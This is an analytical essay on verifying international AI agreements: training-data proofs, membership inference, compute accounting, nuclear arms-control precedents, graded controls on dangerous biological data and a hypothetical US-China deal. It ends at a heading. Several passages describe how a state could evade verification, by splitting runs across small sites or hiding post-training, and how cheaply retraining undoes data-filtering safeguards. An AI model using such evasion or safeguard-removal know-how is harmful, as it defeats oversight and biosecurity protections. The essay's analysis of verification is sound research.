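Recent work has made undeclared data easier to detect. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that fingerprints the data and the weights at every update instead of occasionally saving the whole model. Each record depends on the one before, so altering one creates a mismatch with the next. The system also repeats a random 1% of the updates during training. The fingerprint of the weights is designed so that a hidden change can leave it intact only by affecting a large share of the weights, which makes the change easier to catch when an update is repeated.

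In their tests, the system almost always detected additions, omissions and substitutions when they were large enough, judging by earlier research, to poison a model. They also found that the 2023 memorisation test can't reliably detect added data, which is consistent with what Choi and colleagues had said.

Liu and Sharma mainly want to help researchers trust one another's published results. Their fast version assumes that a developer can't tamper with a disguised program running on the developer's own machines. That seems reasonable for academics competing on a leaderboard, but much less so for a government with a large intelligence service. They suggest a cryptographic alternative to the disguised program, but their speed figures are for the fast version.

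Different chips also round numbers slightly differently, so even an honest repeat of part of a training run doesn't match exactly. In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured these differences on ten graphics processors and used them to set a limit beyond which the verifier rejects a repeated segment. In their tests, this caught every manipulation, while the 2023 protocol and two other earlier methods each missed at least one. However, their method assumes a fixed dataset, as the 2023 protocol does, and aims to catch only changes large enough to show up in the repeated calculations.

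Their scheme is for companies that pay a cloud provider to adapt a model. The provider puts down a deposit and loses it if it fails an audit. The earlier inequality (*p* − *u*) × *L* > *G* also applies, with the deposit as *L* and the chance of a false alarm as *u*.

When Su and colleagues reused a limit under new conditions in their tests, the false alarm rate averaged 0.055% and never exceeded 1.1%. If inspectors checked 200 segments, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 10% at the average rate and about 89% at 1.1%. An agreement between states would therefore need a second, more careful check before anyone lost access to data.

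#### Proofs that keep the data secret

All these checks involve showing somebody the data, the model or both. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by proving to a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The developer publishes a cryptographic commitment to its data and model, which keeps them secret but prevents the developer from changing them later. It then proves that the declared training procedure, run on that data, produces that model. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that the data can stay private but the training procedure can't, because the verifier needs it to check the proof. Labs often regard that procedure as a trade secret too.

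*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system that lets auditors query the committed data later. In principle, an inspector could ask whether the dataset contained a forbidden document and receive a proven yes or no answer.

The main obstacle is the time needed to produce a proof. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that takes about 15 minutes to prove a single update of a small image model. At that speed, proving the 18,000 updates in the GPT-2 experiment would take more than six months, and a language model would probably be slower per update. The paper's own method therefore covers only the finished model's performance. The developer commits to the model, the auditor chooses some test questions, and the developer proves how well the model scores on them. This doesn't prove anything about how the developer trained the model.

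Complete proofs may become practical first for fine-tuning. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) calls some forms of fine-tuning the natural starting point, because they train only a small add-on and leave the large model unchanged. That would suit B's medical labs if they brought a finished model to A's data centre and trained a small add-on there.

| Method | Tested on | Reported cost | Can it find undeclared data in a declared run? |
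|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Language models with up to 1 billion parameters | 1.3% of training compute, plus any retraining | Large additions, but not always small ones |
| Liu and Sharma | Language models with up to 2 billion parameters | Up to 19% more training time and 11% more memory | Yes, if nobody tampers with the recording program |
| Su and colleagues | Language, vision and image-generating models | 14.3% more computation | Only if it changes the calculations noticeably |
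| Liang and colleagues | Language models with up to 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds for the main operations in one proof, at the largest size | No |

The two-trillion-parameter threshold in China's draft export rules is a thousand times the size of the largest model in Liu and Sharma's tests. Nobody seems to have published a test of the methods on a model that large, though nothing in these results shows that they would fail.

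### Testing the finished model

If a lab won't share its records, inspectors may have only the finished model to examine. Membership inference uses a model's behaviour to test whether its developer trained it on a particular item. A model usually has a lower loss on text from its training data, but it also has a low loss on any text that is easy to predict. The strongest tests therefore train many "reference" models, some with the item and some without, and compare the inspected model with both groups.

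Researchers often score these tests by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a test ranks a random item from the training data above a random item from outside it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than random guessing, and an AUC of 1 is perfect.

The largest experiment is in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025), which trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. Under typical training conditions, the highest AUC was 0.699, for a model with 85 million parameters, and the AUC for the largest model was 0.553. Each attack used 128 reference models, so an inspector copying this approach on a frontier model would have to pay to train 128 more models of a similar size.

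Membership inference is more accurate when the model has trained on the same data more than once. When Hayes and colleagues trained a small model for two passes over half the data instead of one pass over all of it, the test's AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744. Labs often repeat their most expensive data in training, so membership inference might work better on that data than on ordinary web pages.

Tests that need no reference models take less computation, and some of their early results looked excellent. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains why many of those results were misleading. One popular benchmark used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as training data and articles from after the start of 2023 as unseen data. Writing changes over six years, so a simple word-counting program with no access to the model could identify 94.7% of the older articles while wrongly flagging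 5% of the newer ones.

Wang and colleagues made a fairer comparison by using a checkpoint from the middle of a training run. The developers had shuffled the data before training, so the items used before and after the checkpoint were of the same kind. None of the six published tests did significantly better than chance on Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. The tests may still work on some kinds of text, such as computer code.

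A newer method did better on larger models. *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) looks at the words that are hardest for a model to predict, and reports an AUC of about 0.74 on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and 0.77 on the 70-billion-parameter version. Both results come from one collection of clinical text. On the smaller model, the test found 12.42% of the training items with false alarms limited to 1%.

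That would not be enough to accuse a government of cheating over a single document. Suppose inspectors test 10,000 documents, of which the lab trained on 100. The test would correctly flag about 12 and wrongly flag 99, so only about one flag in nine would be correct.

Inspectors would do better to test for a whole dataset than for a single document, because weak evidence from many documents adds up. If the scores follow a bell curve, an AUC of 0.55 means that the average score for training items is about 0.18 standard deviations higher than for unseen ones. With 1,000 items of each kind, that difference would be about four times its standard error. The comparison works only if the unseen items are otherwise similar to the training items, which was not true of the Wikipedia benchmark. Country A could ensure this by setting aside a random thousand patient records before giving Country B any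 access. It could later test whether one of B's other models did better on the shared records than on the ones set aside. A difference would suggest that the model had been trained on the shared records, but finding no difference would not rule this out. A would also need B's permission to test a secret military model.

### Undeclared training

Even a perfect check on a declared training run can't rule out an undeclared one, so recent plans for verifying AI agreements begin by accounting for compute.

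Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the job into four checks:

- The lab really did the training and other work it declared.
- The models, data and code it declared comply with the rules.
- It did no undeclared large-scale work in the data centres it declared.
- It has no hidden data centres or large hidden collections of chips.

A proof of training data would help with the first two. The other two require inspectors to find the chips and account for the time they spent running. Baker and colleagues chose to account for chips rather than data because data takes up so little space that searching for it would be more intrusive.

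Suppose a state declares 100,000 chips, which can do 10 million chip-days of work in 100 days. Inspectors confirm that declared work used 9.5 million chip-days, leaving 500,000 unexplained. If the agreement forbids undeclared runs of more than a million chip-days, the gap is too small for one. Harack and colleagues make the general point that, because total computing power is known and finite, each activity inspectors confirm leaves less room for hidden ones, unless the state has secret chips.

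But 500,000 chip-days is plenty for smaller runs. By the earlier estimate, training a model on the 1,928 tasks in Mercor's guide would cost about $4.6 million in compute. At $2 per chip-hour, that is roughly 96,000 chip-days, so the gap has room for five such runs. Compute accounting could therefore rule out a secret frontier model, but it could easily miss secret post-training on a small, valuable dataset. Baker and colleagues similarly acknowledge that their plan could check a rule that applied to 90% of a frontier model's training data, but not necessarily one that applied to all of it.

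*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) also starts with locating the chips. Inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras, or newer chips would report their own location. Inspectors would then rule out sites too small for a large run and check how the others use their chips, partly by repeating some of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust. The size cutoff might have to be very low, because a state trying to hide a large run could spread it over many sites with about 5,000 chips each.

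Scher and Thiergart expect most of the methods they describe to need years of research, but they think physical inspections could begin at once. Harack and colleagues think states can't yet verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing, but could after about five years of serious effort. They think agreements to share resources would be easier, as long as the sharing state can tolerate the risk of misuse.

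Promises obtained in exchange for data access are much more useful when they are easier to check. Checking a promise to declare large training runs depends mainly on counting chips, which inspectors might be able to do well enough within a few years. To check a promise never to train on a particular dataset, they would also have to examine every small run.

### The cost of disclosure

Every check also reveals something to the other side. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main obstacle to arms control. Monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that it endangers the state's security. If inspectors need to see more than the state can safely reveal, no deal is possible, even when both sides would prefer one to an arms race.

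Harack and colleagues give two examples of concerns about secrecy hindering verification. Saddam Hussein kept obstructing UN weapons inspectors in Iraq partly because he feared they would learn how his security apparatus worked, and that foreign powers would use this knowledge to attack his regime. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification system, partly because inspectors would have to look into the civilian biotechnology industry, including its trade secrets.

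The problem is worse with AI, because an inspector who copies a model's weights has the model itself, while a missile inspector leaves only with knowledge about the missile. If B had to disclose all its training data to prove that it had not misused A's records, it might also reveal information more valuable than those records.

The trade-off also depends on politics. Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make arms control possible. States that had expected each other to cheat may then take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive verification. If so, better technology for inspecting AI labs might go unused for years and then become important within a few months.

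#### Nuclear weapons

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, is a good example of how rivals can manage this trade-off. It took effect in February 2011. Twice a year, each side gave the other a list of its missiles, launchers and bombers, with their locations and an identifying number for each weapon. Between lists, each notified the other when it moved or destroyed a weapon. By early 2023, the two countries had exchanged more than 25,000 notifications.

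Inspectors checked the declarations by visiting bases at short notice, up to 18 times a year. They could choose a missile and count its warheads, which the host had covered to hide their design. Satellites helped to guard against undeclared weapons, since missile silos and submarine bases are hard to hide.

The treaty had more cautious rules for telemetry, the measurements a missile sends back during a test flight. Each year the two sides shared telemetry from an equal number of launches, up to five, and each chose which of its own launches to include. None of the treaty's limits depended on this information, so it served mainly to build confidence. The treaty's predecessor, START I, had required telemetry from nearly every test flight because it limited how much weight missiles could carry. The later treaty dropped that limit, so it could require less telemetry.

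The exchange of data ended before the treaty did. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 and stopped sending most of its data. The United States responded by withholding its own lists, notifications and telemetry, which it said was meant to bring Russia back into compliance. This attempt to use data as leverage failed, and Russia had not returned when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had chosen to give up American data by suspending its own, so it could evidently bear the loss. After the suspension, both countries still announced their missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement, because neither wanted the other to mistake a test for an attack.

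The organisation that monitors the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 shares data with no such conditions. More than 300 stations around the world monitor for shock waves in the ground, sound waves in the oceans and the air, and traces of radioactive material. They send their measurements to the International Data Centre in Vienna, which analyses them and gives both the raw data and the results to every member state. The centre leaves governments to judge whether an event was a nuclear test, and they can run their own analysis on the same measurements. The system detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017, although the treaty has never entered into force.

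Outsiders can gather evidence of a nuclear explosion from the shaking of the ground, without the responsible country's cooperation or access to its secrets. A training run gives them no comparable sign of what data the lab is using. Very small nuclear explosions can escape detection, and small training runs can similarly go unnoticed because of gaps in compute accounting.

#### Inspecting data without copying it

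An AI agreement would need something like the covers on the warheads. Choi and colleagues suggest that a developer could give the verifier only hashes of its data and weights, and supply the originals on a secure computing cluster with no outside connection that both sides trust. Baker and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in which much information can enter the cluster but very little can leave, perhaps only whether the lab passed. The audit protocol between the United States and China made a simpler compromise by letting inspectors view some sensitive details but not copy them.

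The two sides would first have to agree on a cluster that neither had secretly tampered with, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". They would also have to decide in advance which tests to run. The American inspectors who read Chinese audit papers could follow up on anything that looked odd. Inspectors who receive only a pass or fail result can't do that, so they would probably miss a violation that nobody had thought to test for.

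## Dangerous data that rivals may both want restricted

Some data is too dangerous to offer a rival in a deal. A dataset from which a model can learn how to make a pathogen more harmful may be scarce, valuable and easy to withhold, but a state that traded it would arm its rival and anyone who later stole the rival's copy. It makes more sense for both states to keep such data away from everyone else.

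Two rival countries could both restrict data that would help someone cause an epidemic without either offering the other anything in return, because an epidemic that starts in one country can reach the other within days. The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar shared interest in 1968, when both backed a treaty to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons even as they continued their own arms race.

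Each state does need some assurance about the others. Suppose that keeping a dataset private saves a state *b* in expected harm and costs it *c* in slower research, but that this works only if *m* other holders of similar data also keep theirs private. If each of them does so with probability *s*, independently of the rest, restriction is worthwhile when

*b* × *sᵐ* > *c*.

Suppose *b* is 10, *c* is 4 and *s* is 90%. With one other holder, the left side is 9, which is above 4, so the state restricts its data. With ten other holders, the left side is about 3.5, which is below 4, so the state has little reason not to publish. An agreement would help by raising *s*, and it would work best where few others hold the data.

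### Why control may be easier

In biology, producing the data often costs far more than training the model. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black estimate in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that AlphaFold 2 cost about $1 million to train in 2021 and might cost as little as $50,000 on 2026 hardware. The Protein Data Bank, which supplied its training data, cost billions. In four months, three graduate students built Boltz-1, an open model that matches the accuracy of the later AlphaFold 3.

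Limits on compute would miss models like these. The largest model in a recent British study had 3 billion parameters and trained on about 315 billion tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 5.7 × 10²¹ operations, less than a ten-thousandth of the 10²⁶ threshold in China's draft export rules.

The most worrying data comes from experiments that measure what a change to a virus does, and relatively few laboratories can do this work. Most of it takes place in the United States, according to *Why Data Governance Is the Key to AI Biosecurity*, the notes to an interview with two supporters of restrictions. Much of the data doesn't exist yet. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026) reports a US National Academies finding that well-curated biological datasets are scarce outside a few areas, such as protein sequences and structures.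 A government can set conditions before an experiment begins, when there is no data to copy.

### A proposal for graded access

At a 2025 meeting marking 50 years since biologists drew up safety rules for genetic engineering at the Asilomar conference, more than 100 researchers endorsed data controls to prevent harmful uses of AI. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke et al., 2026) turns that idea into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), based on what a model could learn from the data.

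| Level | What a model could learn | Who could use the data |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | Anyone |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Users whose access the provider logs and limits |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause pandemics in animals behave, including whether they might spread to people | Users who have proved their identity |
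| BDL-3 | How viruses that infect people spread, cause disease and resist treatment | Users with approval for a particular purpose, inside a secure system |
| BDL-4 | What would make a potential pandemic virus more dangerous than its natural form | Users who pass screening in advance, inside a secure system with closer monitoring |

At the top two levels, researchers would train models inside a secure system, which would not release the weights of models trained on highly hazardous data. Health researchers already use such systems, including OpenSAFELY in England, but not for large AI training runs. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to fund one with enough computing power for those runs.

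Congress would also create an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. The board would write the rules, and the scientist in charge of a project would classify its data before collecting any. A local or regional committee would then review that decision by a guaranteed deadline, and the board would review the most worrying kinds of experiment itself. Scientists could appeal to a separate body. Unlike many earlier American rules on risky research, these would bind private companies as well as laboratories with government grants.

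The proposal has two main exemptions. It covers only new data, so everything already published stays available. Governments would also lift the restrictions on data about a pathogen that was causing a significant outbreak.

The definitions of the levels still need work. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise an older American policy for asking scientists whether an experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to make a pathogen more infectious, because people interpret such a vague standard differently. But their own definitions use the same phrase. They expect the board to replace it with objective rules that specify virus families, measurements and quantities of data.

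They also say the system can last only if every country with significant biological laboratories adopts similar rules. They expect governments to manage this eventually, since no country gains from the spread of dangerous abilities, but they don't explain how governments would check on one another.

### What happens when developers leave data out

Restricting data is useful only if a model that never sees it stays bad at the dangerous task. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this on language models with 6.9 billion parameters, trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The strictest filter removed documents with two or more entries from a list of suspicious terms, which made up 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training. A milder version used a small model to review flagged documents in the final stage and restore the harmless ones. The review took less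 than 1% as much compute as the training.

The researchers tested the models on harmless questions that serve as a proxy for dangerous biological knowledge. On the standard multiple-choice version, always picking the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also wrote a version in which the model judges each answer separately, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. On multiple choice, the filtered models scored lower than the unfiltered one, but circuit breaking, which scrambles a finished model's processing of dangerous topics, reduced scores slightly more. Filtering had no noticeable effect on unrelated knowledge.

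The filtered models also withstood attempts to restore the knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, whereas earlier safeguards usually failed within several hundred steps. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles, which quickly undid circuit breaking, did not restore the knowledge.

But the filtered models could still use dangerous information they were given, and did well when the researchers included a passage containing the answer. If the restricted data leaked, an attacker might therefore be able to use it with a filtered model without any retraining.

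The 10,000 steps of retraining were also cheap. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that reversing this safeguard would take less than $100 of computing if the attacker already had suitable data. The harmless text and test questions that O'Brien and colleagues used cost more than $200,000 to produce, and dangerous material would presumably be harder to assemble. An attacker would therefore have much more trouble getting the data than paying for the retraining.

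#### Biological models

The developers of Evo 2, an open model trained on DNA sequences, left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (the group that includes people, animals and plants) out of its training data. As a result, the model predicted those viruses poorly. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) retrained it on some genomes of such viruses. This partly restored its ability, including on a virus that was absent from both rounds of training, but it remained well behind a specialised tool. Across unseen viruses in general, the gain was not clearly larger than after retraining on viruses that infect only bacteria.

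Nobody had trained an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so nobody could tell how much ability the exclusion had removed. Maiwald and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and elsewhere, avoided this problem by training protein models in five sizes, with and without viral proteins in the training data. One test was to predict how mutations affect a protein. From the smallest size to the largest, the filtered models improved 36% as much as the unfiltered ones on viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins.

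In models with 650 million parameters, removing just 0.11% of the training entries reduced performance on viral proteins nearly two-thirds as much as removing 4.8%. This is encouraging for a proposal to restrict only a little data. However, each model was trained only once, and a single virus family accounted for about three-quarters of the drop in one of the largest filtered models. The tests also measure skill with viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm.

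Retraining on the missing proteins restored almost all of the lost performance and cost less than $80 even for the largest model. The cost rises with model size, and Maiwald and colleagues think it could become a real obstacle for much larger models. But even a hundredfold increase would keep it under $8,000, which many attackers could afford. According to AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), developers have sometimes cited filtering as a reason to release a model's weights openly, but that reason is weak when anyone can download the missing data.

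### Data that is already public

Most of the data needed to retrain protein models is in the public domain, and the proposed levels would leave it there. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* found that 46% of the models it examined share their training data. Only 1.4% of the biological models other than large language models have any safeguards. In Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), Jassi Pannu, who co-wrote the proposal, says that developers who exclude viral data are guessing, because they have no expert guidance on which data is dangerous.

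A rule for new data would therefore do little at first. It would matter more as laboratories produced better measurements than the public ones, if dangerous abilities depend on those measurements. Righetti and colleagues think data may be a strong bottleneck but say this is uncertain. AI agents might also build new datasets from results scattered through the appendices of published papers, which restrictions on new experiments would not prevent.

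Delay may be a more realistic aim than permanent denial. BlueDot's *Build biological data access controls* argues that restrictions could cause a meaningful delay, but says nobody is doing the research to confirm this. Work by Maiwald and colleagues suggests that the second claim is overstated, though they didn't measure how long a restriction would delay anyone.

### Models that infer what is missing

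A more capable model might infer the withheld information from data that remains public. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models already use genetic sequences alone to predict how well a virus will reproduce, without the experimental measurements that the higher levels would restrict. They say the levels will need revision if large amounts of ordinary sequence data turn out to be enough.

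The evidence so far is mixed. In the protein experiments, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with model size, though it would be expected to shrink if larger models could easily fill in what was missing. Excluding some virus families had little effect on the model's skill with others, so skill with a family seems to depend on examples from that family. But when the researchers retrained the largest filtered model on measurements of non-viral proteins, it closed 63% of its original gap on viral proteins, and 33% on a separate set of tests. An unfiltered model with the same retraining still did better.

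These were small, specialised models. The best general-purpose models of late 2026 can reason through problems and run other software, so they may be much better at inferring the missing data. An AI system that can direct laboratory experiments could also obtain the data by measurement.

### Outbreaks and defensive research

Vaccine researchers need much of the same data as someone planning an attack. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) considers how the proposal might have worked in January 2020. Scientists shared the first genome of the new virus on 10 January, and within weeks laboratories around the world were studying how it infected cells. Some of those studies would probably have fallen under BDL-3 or BDL-4. The outbreak exemption would have required a panel to lift the restrictions before anyone knew how far the virus would spread.

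An automatic exemption might work better, such as one that starts as soon as a government reports an unknown disease to the WHO. It would sometimes open access to data about an outbreak that soon ended, and nobody could withdraw that data afterwards. That seems acceptable, since delaying a vaccine by a few weeks in a pandemic could kill a great many people.

Scientists would also have to give up some professional rewards. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), by an academic who serves on promotion committees, points out that these committees have only recently learned to value openly released software and models. Committees may give little credit for a model shared only with approved users. Researchers would probably also doubt the career value of producing data that few colleagues could see.

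### States that want the data for themselves

Rivals may agree that nobody else should have dangerous data while each wants to keep using it. *Treat Biological Data as a Strategic Resource*, from a US commission on biotechnology, calls biological data especially important for unlocking AI's potential. A government that accepts this advice will want its own laboratories to collect more data, including some that would help develop both vaccines and weapons.

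The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly expanded the largest biological weapons programme in history. It shared the general interest in keeping such weapons out of other hands, but still built its own.

One of the two promises is also much easier to check than the other. Other governments can see when a laboratory publishes restricted data, but they probably can't tell when a military institute secretly trains a model on it. At the processing speed that Maiwald and colleagues assume, their largest model would have taken about 200 chip-days to train, far too few for compute accounting to reveal.

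A ban on publication could also look one-sided to China if American laboratories produce most of the restricted data, because those laboratories would keep using it while Chinese scientists lost access. The two governments could address this concern by letting approved scientists from both countries work in the same secure systems. Developing countries would want similar access, particularly those that treat pathogen samples as a bargaining asset in the WHO negotiations. Giving it to them would make the ban acceptable to more countries, but it would also make leaks more likely.

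## Whether data access could buy a safety agreement

One way to judge whether data access could secure a promise about AI is to write out a complete agreement and look for where it would fail. In this hypothetical example, American vendors may sell certain training environments to six named Chinese labs, and in return those labs let inspectors check their large training runs. Neither government seems to have proposed anything like it. The example assumes that the United States has already restricted such sales, which are legal now.

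### A sample agreement

The two governments agree on a list of environments that simulate office work, such as bookkeeping, customer service and contract review. The list leaves out hacking, biology and AI research. Vendors add new environments every month, and each lab's licence runs for a month at a time.

A neutral company hosts the environments on its own servers, perhaps in Singapore, and the labs never receive copies. Each lab keeps its model at home and connects over the internet. The model chooses an action, such as opening a spreadsheet, and the server sends back what the screen would show. This repeats until the model finishes the task, and then the server sends a score. The lab's training program needs only the screens and the score, so the grading code can stay on the company's servers. The arrangement resembles training in place, except that the lab doesn't have to send its model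 abroad.

In return, each lab declares any training run above 10²⁶ operations thirty days before it starts, keeps records of how it uses its chips, and admits inspectors to check the declarations against the records. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) expected the few companies capable of frontier runs to start only one or two each per year. At that rate, inspectors would have about a dozen runs a year to follow.

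| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Gives | Monthly licences for new office-work environments | Notice of large training runs and access for inspectors |
| Sees | Declarations, chip records and what each lab buys | What inspectors recorded, and the reasons for any suspension |
| Can revoke | Environments that vendors have not yet released | Inspectors' access |
| Cannot take back | Skills that the labs' models have learned | Information that inspectors have already seen |

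Penalties increase with the seriousness of the offence. A late declaration delays the next month's delivery of environments, a refused inspection stops deliveries until the inspectors are let in, and a confirmed secret run stops them for a year.

Hosting the environments makes them harder to copy, but a determined lab could still record what it sees. If it made 64 attempts at each of the 1,928 tasks in Mercor's guide and repeated this five times, it would have recorded more than 600,000 attempts. Its engineers could use these records to rebuild many of the tasks, and could train later models on the successful attempts. So the United States can effectively withhold only the tasks that vendors haven't released yet. Labs would still want these new tasks, because a model stops learning from a task once it always succeeds at it.

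The host would see every action the Chinese models take and every score they get, and American intelligence agencies would like to have those records. The agreement would have to make the host delete them, and China would have to trust that it did. China would probably also object that only its own labs face inspection. Daley's agreement avoids this objection by having both countries declare their runs, but if the United States opened its labs as well as its data market, it would want more in return.

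### Why the two matters belong in one deal

Negotiators call this issue linkage, which means joining separate matters in one deal so that each side accepts something it would otherwise refuse. Suppose inspections would benefit the United States by 80 and harm China by 60 through lost secrecy, while sales of the environments would benefit China by 90 and harm the United States by 40 through lost advantage. China would refuse inspections alone and the United States would refuse the sales alone, but a deal that includes both would leave the United States 40 better off and China 30 better off.

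Data access and a safety agreement are linked only if one stops when the other does. The Associated Press reported that at their September 2026 summit, the United States and China announced an AI incident channel alongside tariff cuts on roughly $30 billion of goods and a Chinese promise to import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in 2027 and 2028. The published terms do not end the coal purchases if a government fails to report an AI incident, so the announcement did not link these issues.

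Linking data access to safety also means that a dispute over one can disrupt talks on the other. When the US and China held AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the discussion drifted into politics and trade. Singer (2026) adds in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the Chinese side wanted export controls lifted.

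Some commentators would therefore keep safety out of bargaining. A September 2026 column reprinted in Jewish World Review argues that "existential risks can't become bargaining chips" and that the talks need protection from the wider economic contest. This seems right about incident warnings, which both governments want anyway, but less convincing about inspections of training runs, because China has little reason to accept those without getting something in return.

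### How likely detection has to be

As before, the threat of a cut-off deters cheating only if the chance of detection times the loss from the cut-off exceeds the gain from cheating, or *p* × *L* > *G*. Suppose a secret training run is worth 100 to China and, for now, that detection always leads to a cut-off. In the table, the losses for data come from the earlier examples of fast-ageing and slow-ageing data, and the loss of 200 for chips is an assumption.

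| What China would lose | Cut-off loss | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| Data that ages slowly | 29 | No rate is high enough |
| Data that ages fast, with a domestic substitute after a year | 130 | More than 77% |
| Data that ages fast | 212.5 | More than 47% |
| Access to chips | 200 | More than 50% |
| Chips and slow-ageing data | 229 | More than 44% |
| Chips and fast-ageing data | 412.5 | More than 24% |

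Nobody has measured any of these values for a real lab, so the percentages show only how the parts of the agreement affect one another. The loss of 130 is probably the best match for office-work environments. Labs need new tasks often, but China could build up its own supply within a year or two.

The last two rows assume that the losses add up, but they may not. A lab without new chips can't run as many attempts at a task, so losing the tasks as well would hurt it less. If a fifth of the data's value depended on having the chips, the combined loss would be 370 and the threshold 27%. But a lab with plenty of chips can use them to generate its own data, and a lab that loses both can't, which would make the combined loss larger than the sum. Either way, the threshold stays well below the figure for chips or data alone.

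False alarms raise the chance of detection needed to deter cheating. If China stood a 10% chance of losing access despite keeping its promise, the required chance of detection would rise from 47% to 57% for fast-ageing data, and from 24% to 34% with chips included. Hesitation to cut off access would also raise it. If Washington did so for only half of the violations it found, the requirement for fast-ageing data would rise from 47% to 94%. With both problems, fast-ageing data could not deter cheating even if every violation were detected, and data and chips together would require a 68% chance of detection.

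Washington would have a good reason to hesitate before it stopped selling the environments, because China would then expel the inspectors. Suppose the United States expects inspections to be worth 80, and a small violation shows that they are worth only 60. That is still more than the 40 it loses by selling the environments, so Washington would prefer to complain and continue the agreement. China could then cheat a little without much risk. The smaller penalties are meant to prevent this, since a one-month delay punishes a violation without ending the agreement.

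The formula also treats China as a single actor. If a military institute ran the secret training, the army would benefit while Alibaba and the other labs lost their environments. The labs might lobby against the cheating, but they probably wouldn't know about it.

### When one side expects to grow stronger

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when a settlement would leave both better off. One answer is the commitment problem, in which each side doubts that the other will keep its promises once it grows stronger, since its interests may change and no court can make it comply. The problem is especially bad when a concession itself makes the other side more powerful. Fearon's example is Finland, which in 1939 refused Soviet demands for territory partly because giving it up would have made later demands harder to resist.

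Training environments have the same drawback, because Chinese labs would use them to catch up and then need them less. Suppose China would lose 212.5 if it were cut off in the first year, 130 in the second and 60 in the third, and that inspectors have an 80% chance of detecting a secret run. The expected penalty would be 170, then 104, then 48, which would deter cheating worth 100 in the first two years but not in the third. If both governments foresaw this, China might start preparing a secret run in the second year, and Washington might hold back its best environments from the start.

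China also has reason to doubt Washington, because once inspectors had visited every data centre and learned how the labs worked, the United States could stop the sales and keep the knowledge. Monthly licences help both sides a little, since neither would gain much by walking away in any one month, but they don't change who will be stronger in three years. Scher and Thiergart see a similar difficulty in shared controls on chip exports, which seem hard to protect against a member that later decides to break the agreement.

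A temporary agreement could still be worth having if it gave inspectors time to develop better methods. The agreement would need to offer the labs a different reward once they no longer depended on the data.

The size of the prize also matters. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of a series on tamper-resistant AI chips, model an agreement whose collapse would start an unrestricted race between two powers. They give continued cooperation a value of 1, and give both defeat and a catastrophe that harms everyone a value of 0. Cheating doesn't pay as long as

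value of winning × chance of avoiding catastrophe × chance that the first cheater wins < 1.

If winning is worth 1.5 times as much as cooperating and an unrestricted race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, a state should keep the agreement unless cheating first would give it a better than 74% chance of winning. If winning is worth twice as much as cooperating, that threshold falls to about 56%. Access to data could make cooperation more valuable. If it raised that value by 10%, the 74% threshold would rise to 81%, making the agreement only somewhat more stable.

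Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that states would probably rather lose to a rival than face a catastrophe, so the model may understate the temptation to cheat. The model also shows why a leader might refuse to join. With the same values, a state with an 80% chance of winning can expect 1.08 from the race and only 1 from the agreement. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the weaker state could offer concessions. In this example, a concession to the leader worth slightly more than 0.08 would be enough.

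### China offers robot data

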